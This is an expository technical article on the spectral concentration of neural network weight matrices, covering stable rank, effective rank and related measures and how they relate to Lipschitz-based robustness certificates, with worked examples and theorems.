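# Spectral concentration of neural network weight matrices and its use in bounding network behaviour

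## Background: how a layer stretches its input, and what a robustness certificate says

Spectral concentration is the degree to which a few directions dominate the way a matrix stretches its input. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, a table of numbers that training adjusts. The matrix may make an input that points one way ten times longer, but shrink an input of the same length that points another way or reduce it to zero. The unevenness of this stretching bears on how far the network's output can move when its input changes a little, and therefore on whether a small change can make a classifier switch its answer.

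*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in stability guarantees, describes input changes that people cannot see or hear but that still flip a trained network's prediction. It traces the systematic study of the problem to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that a deliberately computed change to the input could evade support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Szegedy's group also offered a first explanation in terms of stretching. They bounded how much a network could amplify a disturbance as it passed from layer to layer, and the bounds were very large.

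The simplest kind of layer computes ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the input vector, W is the weight matrix, b is a fixed offset, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Only W can amplify a difference between two inputs, because adding b shifts both results by the same amount and ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers.

### Singular values and three norms

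Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, which splits its action into three steps. In symbols,

W = UΣVᵀ.

The matrix Vᵀ rotates the input, possibly with a reflection. Σ then stretches it along the coordinate axes by non-negative factors σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ ..., and U rotates the result. These factors are the singular values of W, and together they form its spectrum. The columns v1, v2, ... of V are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the columns u1, u2, ... of U are mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the decomposition amounts to the rule Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. Anderson's course slides from Columbia University, *Singular value decomposition*, start from the geometric picture that a matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipse or its higher-dimensional counterpart, and the singular values are the lengths of the half-axes.

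The 2×2 matrix W with rows (−4, 3) and (6, 8) sends the direction v1 = (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 10) and the perpendicular direction v2 = (−0.8, 0.6) to (5, 0). It therefore maps the unit circle to an ellipse that reaches 10 units up and down and 5 units to either side. These two lengths, 10 and 5, are the singular values of W, and every input of length one has an output of length between 5 and 10.

None of this requires a square matrix. Lecture notes from Boston University give the example of the matrix with rows (4, 11, 14) and (8, 7, −2), which maps the unit sphere in three dimensions onto an ellipse. Because the output has only two dimensions, the matrix has to send one direction to zero, in this case the direction of (2, −2, 1).

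The decomposition also writes W as a sum of pieces, σ1u1v1ᵀ + σ2u2v2ᵀ + ..., each of which responds to a single input direction. In the 2×2 example, the first piece has rows (0, 0) and (6, 8), and the second has rows (−4, 3) and (0, 0). Keeping only the first k pieces gives the best approximation of W by a matrix of rank k (the rank is the number of non-zero singular values). Anderson notes that the largest error on an input of length one is exactly the first singular value left out, which is 5 if we keep only the first piece of the example. When the singular values fall off quickly, the first few pieces come close to reproducing W.

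Three common measures of a matrix's size are functions of its singular values alone:

- The spectral norm is σ1, the most that W can stretch any input. In the example it is 10.
- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example it is √125, or about 11.2.
- The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, here 15.

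Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, list the inequalities that tie them together. For a matrix of rank r,

spectral ≤ Frobenius ≤ nuclear ≤ √r × Frobenius ≤ r × spectral.

The first three quantities are equal when only one singular value is non-zero, and the last three are equal when all r non-zero singular values are the same. Stable rank and effective rank, covered in the next section, are meant to express in one number where a matrix lies between these two extremes.

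### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

A network chains several layers together, and the ReLUs between them make its response depend on where the input lies. The dependence has a simple form, though. At a given input each ReLU either passes its number through unchanged or outputs zero, so it acts as multiplication by 1 or by 0. Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, use this to write out the Jacobian of a ReLU network, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For a network with K weight matrices and no ReLU after the last one, it is

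J(x) = W_K D_{K−1} W_{K−1} ⋯ D_1 W_1,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The Jacobian stays the same throughout any region of inputs that produces the same pattern of ones and zeros. Inside such a region the network is just a matrix plus an offset, with singular values of its own.

A small network shows the effect. Its first layer uses the 2×2 matrix above with no offset, and its output is the sum of the two ReLU units: f(x) = ReLU(−4x₁ + 3x₂) + ReLU(6x₁ + 8x₂). Where both units are active, the Jacobian is (2, 11), with norm √125 ≈ 11.2. Where only the second is active, it is (6, 8), with norm 10. The norm is 5 where only the first is active and 0 where neither is. Each of these four activation patterns occurs for some input.

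The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Distances are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. For a linear layer, L is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. For a network, L is the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian over all inputs, which is about 11.2 for the tiny network. Restricting the inputs to a region, such as the neighbourhood of one image, gives a local Lipschitz constant, which is never larger than the global one.

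ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative, and this complicates the link between L and the Jacobian. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that the equality still holds with a generalised Jacobian at the kinks, built from the Jacobians at nearby smooth points. They also showed that software can compute the wrong derivative at a kink. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch's automatic differentiation returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Such failures require special coincidences among the weights, so they occur in only a vanishing fraction of all possible weight settings.

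The Euclidean Lipschitz constant L of a ReLU network is NP-hard to compute exactly, and the number of activation patterns can grow exponentially with the number of units. For two other common ways of measuring distance, Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable approximation. In practice, people use an upper bound on L. The easiest to compute is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which for the tiny network is √2 × 10, or about 14.1.

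Some networks have no finite L. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain attention layers, which use the input to compute the weights they apply to it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), explains that the resulting sensitivity grows with the size of the input and the length of the sequence. A standard attention layer has a Lipschitz constant on any bounded region but none that holds everywhere. The global form of the certificate below therefore applies to networks of ordinary linear and convolutional layers, and a transformer needs either restricted inputs or a changed architecture.

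### The margin certificate

A classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. Suppose the top logit leads the runner-up by a margin m, and suppose the map from input to logits has Lipschitz constant at most L. Then no change to the input of Euclidean length less than

m / (√2 · L)

can alter the predicted class. This length is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave a short proof, which runs as follows.

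Suppose the input changes by δ, and let a be the vector of resulting changes in the logits. By the definition of L, the length of a is at most L‖δ‖. The predicted class's logit starts at least m above every other class's. If the predicted class's logit changes by a₁ and another class's by a₂, the gap between them shrinks by at most |a₁| + |a₂|. Because a₁² + a₂² is at most (L‖δ‖)², this sum is at most √2 · L‖δ‖, a value it reaches when |a₁| = |a₂| = L‖δ‖/√2. So if √2 · L‖δ‖ is less than m, the prediction does not change.

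With m = 2 and L = 10, the certified radius is 2/(10√2), or about 0.14. An input change of length 0.1 moves the logits by at most 1 and reduces the top logit's lead by at most 1.41, so at least 0.59 of the lead remains. At length 0.1414, the logits can move by 1.414, which is just enough for the top logit to fall by 1 while another rises by 1, producing a tie. Beyond that length, the certificate does not determine whether the class changes. The factor √2 comes from using Euclidean distance. If one measures changes to inputs and logits by their largest single entry, the factor becomes 2, because both logits can then move by the full amount at once.

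The margin means little without the Lipschitz constant L, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both by 100 and leaves the radius unchanged. The certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate ensures only that it remains wrong nearby. They similarly separate robustness from certifiability. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove it, and another may have a proven radius too small to be useful.

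The margin certificate is attractive because it takes little computation. Once a bound on L is available, it needs only a single run of the network. Exact verification of a ReLU network, which either proves that no change within a given radius alters the class or finds one that does, is NP-complete. Randomised smoothing, in which the classifier takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, works with any network but needs many evaluations, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

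An upper bound on L keeps the certificate valid but shortens the radius, sometimes drastically. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this loss on a small image classifier trained in the usual way, using a close variant of the formula that treats the last layer separately. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median length of the class-changing perturbations found by an attack algorithm was 0.97, about eighty times as long. They estimated that a factor of roughly 40 came from the computed bound exceeding the network's true Lipschitz constant. Using one constant for all inputs instead of a local one accounted for a further factor of 1.13, and the remaining factor of 1.82 was the gap between the local certificate and the attack. These factors are estimates because they approximated the true constants by the largest gradients they could find, but most of the loss appears to come from the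 bound on L and little from the margin argument.

### Adversarial and random perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker, or an optimisation routine simulating one, chooses for the damage it does. For a single matrix, the change that moves the output furthest points along v1, and the matrix stretches it by σ1. Random noise has no preferred direction, so it spreads over all of v1, v2, ..., and most of it may lie in directions that the matrix hardly stretches. Brau and colleagues observe that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

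A random input change of length one is a combination of the n input directions v1, ..., vₙ. Its squared coefficients sum to 1, and each averages 1/n because all directions are equally likely. The squared length of the output is the sum of these squared coefficients, each multiplied by its σᵢ², so on average it is the squared Frobenius norm divided by n. The matrix's typical sensitivity, measured as the root-mean-square stretch of a random change, is therefore the Frobenius norm divided by √n, while its worst-case sensitivity is σ1.

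Two matrices with the same spectral norm can stretch random noise by different amounts. For example, one matrix acting on images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels might have one singular value of 10 and the rest zero, while another has 784 singular values of 10. Random noise of length one comes out of the first with a root-mean-square length of 10/28, about 0.36, and out of the second with length 10. Both have a spectral norm of 10, so at equal margins their certified radius is the same.

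For adversarial changes, the rest of the spectrum matters in a less obvious way. If the 2×2 matrix from earlier directly produces a classifier's two logits, with a margin of 2, its spectral norm of 10 again gives a certified radius of 0.14. The exact distance to the nearest input with a different class is 2/√(10² + 5²), about 0.18, which depends on both singular values. Lowering the second from 5 to 0 increases the distance to 0.2, while raising it to 10 reduces the distance to 0.14, the same as the certified radius. This effect depends on the output directions. If u1 had pointed along the line on which one logit rises as the other falls, the distance would have been 0.14 whatever the second singular value was.

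The certificate uses only the largest stretch. The following sections examine what the rest of the spectrum can add to the certificate, for random noise and for the worst case.

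## Numbers that summarise a spectrum: stable rank, effective rank and their relatives

A layer in a large network can have thousands of singular values, so people who study spectral concentration usually reduce the list to a single number. Most of these numbers can be read as a count of directions. They equal 1 when all the stretching is along one direction, and n when it is spread equally over n directions. Between those extremes they can differ widely, even for a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs.

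The spiked layer in this example has one singular value of 7 and 99 singular values of 0.718. Its squared singular values sum to 49 + 51 = 100, so its Frobenius norm is 10, the same as that of a flat layer whose 100 singular values all equal 1. Random noise of length one therefore has a root-mean-square length of 1 after passing through either layer. Their worst cases differ greatly, however, because the spiked layer stretches one direction sevenfold while the flat layer leaves the length of every input unchanged.

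### Rank, stable rank and the nuclear-to-spectral ratio

The rank counts the non-zero singular values, however small they are, so it is 100 for both layers. It is also 100 for a matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/2⁹⁹, although its few largest singular values account for nearly all of it. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) reports the same mismatch in the connection matrices of 679 real networks, including brain wiring diagrams, food webs and social networks. The rank was often comparable to the number of nodes, while the stable rank was generally below a tenth of that number.

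The stable rank weighs each direction against the strongest one:

stable rank = (σ1² + σ2² + ...) / σ1² = (Frobenius norm)² / (spectral norm)².

The stable rank is 100/49, or 2.04, for the spiked layer and 100 for the flat one. For a layer with n inputs, typical sensitivity is the Frobenius norm divided by √n, so the ratio of worst-case to typical sensitivity is √(n / stable rank). For the spiked layer, this ratio is √(100/2.04) = 7.

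Leaving the squares out of the stable rank gives the nuclear-to-spectral ratio, (σ1 + σ2 + ...) / σ1. For symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, it is usually called the intrinsic dimension. The spiked layer has a nuclear norm of 78.1, so its ratio is 78.1/7, or 11.2. In *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) treat both numbers as cases of the sum Σ(σᵢ/σ1)^p, with p = 2 for the stable rank and p = 1 for the nuclear-to-spectral ratio. Small singular values count for less when p is larger. Each of the 99 small values in the spiked layer adds 0.103 when p = 1 but only 0.0105 when p = 2.

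### Effective rank

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that an algorithm could minimise. Their signal-processing problems came down to adjusting parameters until a matrix lost rank, and gradient methods cannot work on a quantity that takes only whole values. They divided each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives weights pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ1 + σ2 + ...) that add up to 1, as probabilities do. The Shannon entropy of these weights is the spectral entropy,

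H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

with natural logarithms and with zero weights contributing nothing. The effective rank is e^H. In the spiked layer the large singular value has a weight of 0.090 and each small one a weight of 0.0092, so H is 4.48 and the effective rank is 88.7.

Roy and Vetterli proved four properties:

- The effective rank is at least 1, with equality only when a single singular value is non-zero. It is at most the rank, with equality only when all the non-zero singular values are the same.
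- Transposing the matrix or multiplying it by a non-zero constant does not change it.
- Neither does rotating the input or the output.
- For two symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, the effective rank of the sum is at most the sum of the effective ranks. They left open whether this holds for all matrices.

Their worked example is a 4×4 correlation matrix for variables arranged in a ring, with correlation ρ between neighbours and ρ² across the ring. Its rank is 4 for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but its effective rank is 4 at ρ = 0, 3.08 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.49 at ρ = 0.9. They also tried the measure on a simulated problem of locating sources, where the right parameter value makes a matrix lose rank. With slight noise in the data, the minimum of the effective rank still indicated this value, while the smallest singular value barely did.

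Roy and Vetterli derived a precise meaning for "number of significant directions" from a 1960 theorem by Campbell. The theorem concerns a random vector with M components whose variances along its principal axes are σ1, σ2, ..., σM. Forming every product that takes one component from each of R independent copies gives an array of M^R entries. Expanding this array along the principal axes gives M^R coefficients, each with a variance that is a product of R singular values. Campbell showed that if we keep only the K coefficients with the largest variances, the relative error can shrink to zero as R grows, with K growing only about as fast as (e^H)^R. On average, each vector therefore needs e^H of its M coefficients.

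In this derivation, the variances are the singular values themselves. But when a layer receives noise with equal variance in every direction, its output variances are the squares of the singular values. Applying Campbell's argument to those outputs gives about 21 significant directions for the spiked layer, not 88.7.

### Squared or unsquared weights

The figure of 21 comes from the entropy formula with weights pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + ...). Similar entropy measures have been used on gene-expression data. *A classification based framework for quantitative description of large-scale microarray data* credits Alter and colleagues with applying Shannon entropy to the singular value decomposition of such data, where a low value indicates that one or two patterns dominate. *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data* (Cangelosi and Goriely, 2007),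 published in the same year as Roy and Vetterli's paper, used Shannon entropy to estimate how many components are worth interpreting.

Neural network papers use both conventions. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) reports an "SVD entropy" for the attention weights of language models, computed from squared singular values and divided by the logarithm of the number of singular values so that it lies between 0 and 1. The spiked layer scores 0.66 by this definition. With unsquared singular values and the same division, it scores 0.97, which suggests an almost flat spectrum. A reported entropy is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

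The name "effective rank" is no safer. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses it for the participation ratio,

(Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴,

and Ipsen and Saibaba note that it has also served as a name for the stable rank. In what follows, effective rank always means Roy and Vetterli's e^H with unsquared weights.

The participation ratio is 1/Σpᵢ², where Σpᵢ² is the chance that two independent draws pick the same direction, if each direction is drawn with probability pᵢ proportional to its squared singular value. For the spiked layer this chance is 0.243, so the participation ratio is 4.1. Nearly all of the 0.243 comes from drawing the dominant direction twice (0.49² = 0.240). Physicists use Σpᵢ² to diagnose Anderson localisation, in which disorder in a material confines a wave to a small region.

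Thépaut and Verzelen (2021), in *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, place these measures in one family, which they take from the study of biodiversity. An ecologist may ask how many equally common species would be as diverse as the mixture in a forest. Here the species are singular directions. For weights pᵢ and a chosen order s, the effective number is

(Σ pᵢ^s)^(1/(1−s)).

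Order 0 counts the non-zero weights. As s approaches 1, the formula becomes the exponential of the entropy. As s grows without limit, it becomes 1 divided by the largest weight. Low orders give the small singular values more influence. For the spiked layer the family looks like this:

| Order s | Weights from σ | Weights from σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rank: 100 | rank: 100 |
| 1 | effective rank: 88.7 | exponential of the σ² entropy: 20.8 |
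| 2 | (Σσ)²/Σσ²: 60.9 | participation ratio: 4.1 |
| ∞ | nuclear-to-spectral ratio: 11.2 | stable rank: 2.04 |

For the flat layer, every entry is 100. The measures in the table differ because of the long tail of equal small values. If each singular value is half the previous one, every measure except the rank lies between 1.33 and 4.

*Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) compares the participation ratio with the exponential of the entropy for the same weights and concludes that they characterise dimension similarly. This is true for many spectra, but the two differ by a factor of five on the spiked layer when both use squared weights.

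### Why the measures fall in a fixed order

For every non-zero matrix,

stable rank ≤ nuclear-to-spectral ratio ≤ effective rank ≤ rank.

Thibeault and colleagues give a proof, and each step is short.

1. Every ratio σᵢ/σ1 lies between 0 and 1, so squaring it cannot make it larger: σᵢ²/σ1² ≤ σᵢ/σ1. Adding these up over all i gives the stable rank on the left and the nuclear-to-spectral ratio on the right.
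2. The spectral entropy is a weighted average of the numbers −log pᵢ. The smallest of them belongs to the largest weight, p1 = σ1/(σ1 + σ2 + ...), so H is at least −log p1. Now 1/p1 is exactly the nuclear-to-spectral ratio. Taking exponentials shows that e^H is at least that ratio.
3. The entropy of r non-zero weights is at most log r, which it reaches when they are all equal. So e^H is at most r, the rank.

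All four numbers coincide exactly when the non-zero singular values are the same. (Thibeault and colleagues remark that the middle pair agree only for matrices of rank one, but any flat spectrum is a counterexample.)

The participation ratio also lies between the stable rank and the effective rank. It is at least the stable rank because Σσᵢ⁴ is at most σ₁² Σσᵢ², and *MLoRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models for a series of tasks, proves that it is at most the effective rank. It can be smaller or larger than the nuclear-to-spectral ratio. It is smaller in the spiked layer, but for a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.7, the participation ratio is 99.0 and the nuclear-to-spectral ratio is 70.3.

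### A dominant direction can hide behind a high effective rank

The spiked and flat layers have similar effective ranks, 88.7 and 100, but if each layer directly produced a classifier's scores, the spiked layer's certified radius would be one seventh of the flat layer's at equal margins. This is because an attacker can aim a perturbation along v1, and the 99 other directions don't reduce its effect.

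The stable rank is at most the effective rank, so σ1 is at least the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the effective rank. A low effective rank therefore guarantees that the matrix stretches some direction far more than average. However, a certificate requires an upper bound on σ1, and a high effective rank does not provide a useful one.

This gets worse in wider layers. Take a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 singular values, in which one direction again holds 49% of the squared total and the rest share the remainder equally. The stable rank is still 2.04, and the worst-case stretch is now 70 times the typical one. Yet the effective rank is about 9,660, or 97% of its maximum, because the dominant direction's share of the *unsquared* total has fallen from 9% to 1%. The thousands of small values make up the other 99% of that total, although they hold only 51% of the squared total.

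When the tail is short, the effective rank responds more to the largest singular value, though still slowly. Thibeault and colleagues computed it for one large singular value followed by nine equal to 1. The effective rank is 7.9 when the large value is 5, and 2.8 when it is 30. The corresponding stable ranks are 1.36 and 1.01. This matters for robustness because *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (2026) proposes spectral entropy as a refinement of norm-based bounds.

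The stable rank reflects the dominant direction, but it is a ratio, as are the other numbers in the table. Multiplying one layer's weights by 100 leaves them all unchanged and raises the product bound a hundredfold. Bounding an output change with any of them therefore also requires a norm. The stable rank and the Frobenius norm together give σ1 exactly (here, 10/√2.04 = 7), but the margin certificate already uses this spectral norm.

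### Top-k share and condition number

The top-k share is the fraction of the sum of squared singular values that comes from the k largest. For k = 1, it equals 1 divided by the stable rank, which gives 49% for the spiked layer. For k = 10, it is 54% for the spiked layer and 10% for the flat layer. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) tracks the top-10 share, entropy and effective rank of transformer weight matrices during training.

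Some papers instead report how many singular values it takes to reach a given share of the sum of squares, such as 90%. This count is 81 for the spiked layer and 90 for the flat one, so it also barely shows the spike.

The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 7/0.718 = 9.75 for the spiked layer and 1 for the flat one. It depends only on those two values. Shrinking one of the 99 small values to 0.0007 raises it to 10,000 but barely changes the stable rank. A large condition number may therefore come from a strong top direction or from one very weak direction, and only the strong one matters to an attacker. If the smallest singular value is zero, the condition number is infinite, so *MLoRA* and some other works divide by the smallest non-zero value instead.

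### Deleting, adding and multiplying

The Jacobian of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices, with the rows for inactive units removed, and each trained matrix is the sum of its starting value and many updates. Ordinary rank is easy to bound under these operations. Deleting a row or column cannot raise it, the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, and the rank of a product is at most the smaller of the two ranks. Ipsen and Saibaba show with small examples that all three bounds can fail for the stable rank.

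A ReLU can raise a layer's stable rank by deleting a row. Suppose the spiked layer is diagonal, so that each input feeds one unit. Its stable rank is 2.04. If an input leaves the strongest unit's ReLU inactive, that unit's row becomes zero, leaving 99 equal nonzero singular values and a stable rank of 99.

**Sums.** Ipsen and Saibaba's example works by cancellation. Let A and B be diagonal matrices with entries 1000, 2, 2, 2 and −1000, −1, −1, −1. Both have stable ranks barely above 1, but A + B has diagonal entries 0, 1, 1, 1 and a stable rank of 3. The effective ranks of A and B are 1.04 and 1.02, and that of A + B is 3, so Roy and Vetterli's inequality for sums fails for general matrices, a case they had left open.

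The sum of several updates can have unequal singular values even when those of each update are nearly equal. *MLoRA* studies this for Muon, an optimiser that makes each update's singular values nearly equal. If an accumulated update has r singular values whose squares all lie within a fraction ρ of their mean, its stable rank is at least r/(1 + ρ) and its effective rank is at least r/(1 + ρ²). For ρ = 0.5, these bounds are 67% and 80% of r. Whether the squares lie this close to their mean depends on how successive updates overlap.

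The stable rank of a product of matrices can be higher or lower than that of either factor. A diagonal matrix with 99 entries of 1 and one of 7 has a stable rank of 3.02, and replacing the 7 with 1/7 gives a matrix with a stable rank of 99.02. The product of these two matrices is the identity, which has a stable rank of 100. Multiplying the spiked layer by its own transpose gives singular values of 49 and 0.515, and a stable rank of 1.01. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying any square matrix by a suitable invertible matrix can raise its stable rank to its rank or, if the rank is at least 2, bring the stable rank as close to 1 as one likes.

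What remains is a bound that involves the condition number κ of an invertible factor A:

sr(B)/κ² ≤ sr(AB) ≤ κ² · sr(B),

where sr stands for stable rank. If A is the spiked layer, κ² is 95, which for matrices of this size permits almost any value. The stable ranks of individual layers therefore say little about the stable rank of the network's Jacobian unless the layers are nearly flat or one knows how their singular directions line up.

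Ipsen and Saibaba prove that the square root of a matrix's stable rank changes only slightly when the matrix changes slightly. For the spiked layer, any change with a spectral norm of at most 1% of the layer's own keeps the stable rank between 1.73 and 2.38. An arbitrarily small change can, however, raise the ordinary rank by making a zero singular value non-zero.

### What each number costs to compute

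The stable rank is quick to compute. The Frobenius norm takes one pass over the entries, and power iteration estimates σ1. Power iteration starts from a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each round multiplies the vector's component along vᵢ by σᵢ² before rescaling, so the component along v1 grows relative to the component along v2 by a factor of (σ1/σ2)². That factor is 95 for the spiked layer, so a few rounds are enough. Isolating v1 takes many more rounds when the top singular values are close together.

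The nuclear norm and both entropies are sums over the whole spectrum, so computing them exactly normally requires a full singular value decomposition. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, one round of power iteration takes about 34 million multiplications. A full decomposition takes a multiple of 4096³ (about 69 billion), so a hundred rounds of power iteration take less than a twentieth as many multiplications. Thibeault and colleagues point to randomised algorithms for approximating the singular values of very large matrices. These algorithms usually recover only the largest singular values, but the effective rank can depend mostly on the smaller ones. The participation ratio needs no decomposition, because Σσᵢ⁴ is the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW.

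Stopping power iteration too early gives an estimate of the spectral norm σ1 that is too small, so a certified radius computed from it may be too large. Each estimate is the length of Wx for some unit vector x, so apart from rounding it can never exceed the true value.

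## Theorems that bound the worst case from layer norms

The product bound on the Lipschitz constant comes from bounding each layer separately. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, derived it for image classifiers. For a layer φ(x) = ReLU(Wx + b) whose input changes by r,

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖Wr‖ ≤ σ1(W) · ‖r‖.

The offset and the ReLU cannot amplify a difference, so only the spectral norm of W counts. Going through the layers one after another gives

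L ≤ σ1(W_1) · σ1(W_2) ⋯ σ1(W_K).

Other layers can be handled the same way. Max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of a group of numbers, contributes a factor of 1. A convolution is also a matrix, and Szegedy's group computed its spectral norm with a Fourier transform. Other activation functions contribute a factor equal to their steepest slope, which is 1/4 for the sigmoid, although Luo and colleagues found earlier work that used 1.

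In AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, the spectral norms of the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11. Their product is about 790,000, not counting the network's normalisation layers. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but warned that a large one does not mean they exist.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that finding a network's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with two weight matrices.

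The proof needs only a network that adds up the outputs of its ReLU units. The Jacobian of such a network is the sum of the rows of W_1 that belong to active units. If the rows are linearly independent and there are no offsets, every combination of active and inactive units occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum of any subset of the rows. In the tiny network from the Background section, the rows are (−4, 3) and (6, 8), and the longest sum is (2, 11), with length 11.2. With n rows there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and finding the one with the longest sum is a form of maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which is known to be NP-hard.

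### Misaligned top directions

Scaman and Virmaux note that the product bound is exact only if the ReLUs turn each layer's top output direction u1 into the next layer's top input direction v1, so that the change one layer amplifies most becomes the change the next layer amplifies most.

Two copies of the spiked layer from the previous section (one singular value of 7 and 99 of 0.718), with no ReLUs between them, show how much the alignment of top directions can matter. If the first layer's top output direction matches the second's top input direction, the pair stretches one input direction by 49, which equals the product bound. If the two directions are perpendicular, the second layer multiplies the first's strongest output by 0.718, and the true norm is 7 × 0.718 = 5.02. For two random directions in 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.1, which gives a norm of about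 8. If a third spiked layer's top input direction is also perpendicular to the strong outputs of the first two, the true norm is 3.61, while the product is 343. Flat square layers leave no such gap, because they only rotate their input (possibly with a reflection) and scale it by a constant.

An invertible layer stretches every vector by at least its smallest singular value. For two invertible layers, the product bound is therefore at most κ times the true norm of their product, where κ is the smaller of their condition numbers. The spiked pair reaches this limit, with a ratio of 49/5.02 ≈ 9.75, equal to κ.

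A large condition number is not enough to create a gap, however. Suppose two layers each have 99 singular values of 1 and one of 0.001. Each has a condition number of 1,000, but their product always has norm 1. Each layer preserves lengths in 99 of the 100 dimensions, so some direction keeps its length through both. The layers' strong directions can fail to overlap only if there are few enough of them, which requires concentrated spectra.

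Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave a similar explanation for the gap between computed bounds and the stretching they measured on samples in AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The direction that a layer stretches most may be one that the previous layer cannot produce. They also pointed to the ReLU and max-pooling layers, which tend to shrink distances.

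Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, proved an exact result for deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs. Suppose the square weight matrices multiply to the identity, so that the network returns its input unchanged and its true constant is 1. The product bound equals 1 if and only if every weight matrix has a condition number of 1. The proof is short:

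1. The identity has norm 1, and the product bound cannot be smaller than the true norm, so it is at least 1.
2. Suppose it equals 1. The layers before the last one multiply to the inverse of W_K, so the product of their spectral norms is at least ‖W_K⁻¹‖. Hence σ1(W_K) · ‖W_K⁻¹‖ ≤ 1. The left side is the condition number of W_K, which is never below 1, so it is exactly 1.
3. W_K is therefore a rotation or reflection multiplied by a constant. The remaining layers multiply to a matrix of the same kind, and the argument repeats for each of them.
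4. Conversely, if every condition number is 1, every layer stretches all directions equally and the norms multiply without loss.

Here even one direction that a layer shrinks loosens the product bound, because the other layers must together stretch it back. If a layer shrinks a direction to a thousandth, the others must stretch it a thousandfold. Kuang and colleagues conclude that a network with more weights than it needs may be able to lower its product bound without changing what it computes, though the theorem itself covers only linear networks.

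### Inactive units and biases

Some of the slack in the product bound is unrelated to singular values. Kuang and colleagues give the example y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y). Each weight matrix is a single number, so both condition numbers are 1. Since y is never negative, z is always 0, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is a million.

The offsets, or biases, matter too. In another of their constructions, a single input x feeds 100 ReLU units, each with its own offset, and the output adds half of the units and subtracts the other half. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 10, so the product bound is 100. If all the offsets are 1, the units cancel and the output never changes. If the subtracted units have an offset of 1 and the added units −1, only the subtracted units are active when x lies between −1 and 1, and the output has a slope of −50 there.

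These two networks have the same weights, but their true constants are 0 and 50. A method that uses only the weights must return at least 50 for both. Kuang and colleagues point out that this kind of loss can grow in proportion to the width of each layer and compound with depth.

### Rescaling changes the spectrum but not the function

For any positive λ, ReLU(λz) = λ · ReLU(z), so dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by λ and multiplying its outgoing weights by λ does not change the function the network computes. Kuang and colleagues use this to prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network with an arbitrarily large product bound.

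The same rescaling also changes how concentrated each layer's spectrum is. In a network of two 100 × 100 identity matrices with ReLUs between them, every singular value is 1 and the product bound of 1 is exact. Rescaling one unit with λ = 100 gives the second matrix one singular value of 100 and 99 of 1, and raises the product bound to 100. The second matrix's stable rank falls from 100 to 1.01 and its effective rank from 100 to 19.7, and both approach 1 as λ grows. The network's outputs, its Jacobian and its true Lipschitz constant of 1 do not change.

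Two networks can therefore agree on every input even though a layer has a stable rank of 100 in one and nearly 1 in the other. A single layer's concentration is not a property of the function the network computes, so the layer's stable rank cannot by itself show how robust the network is.

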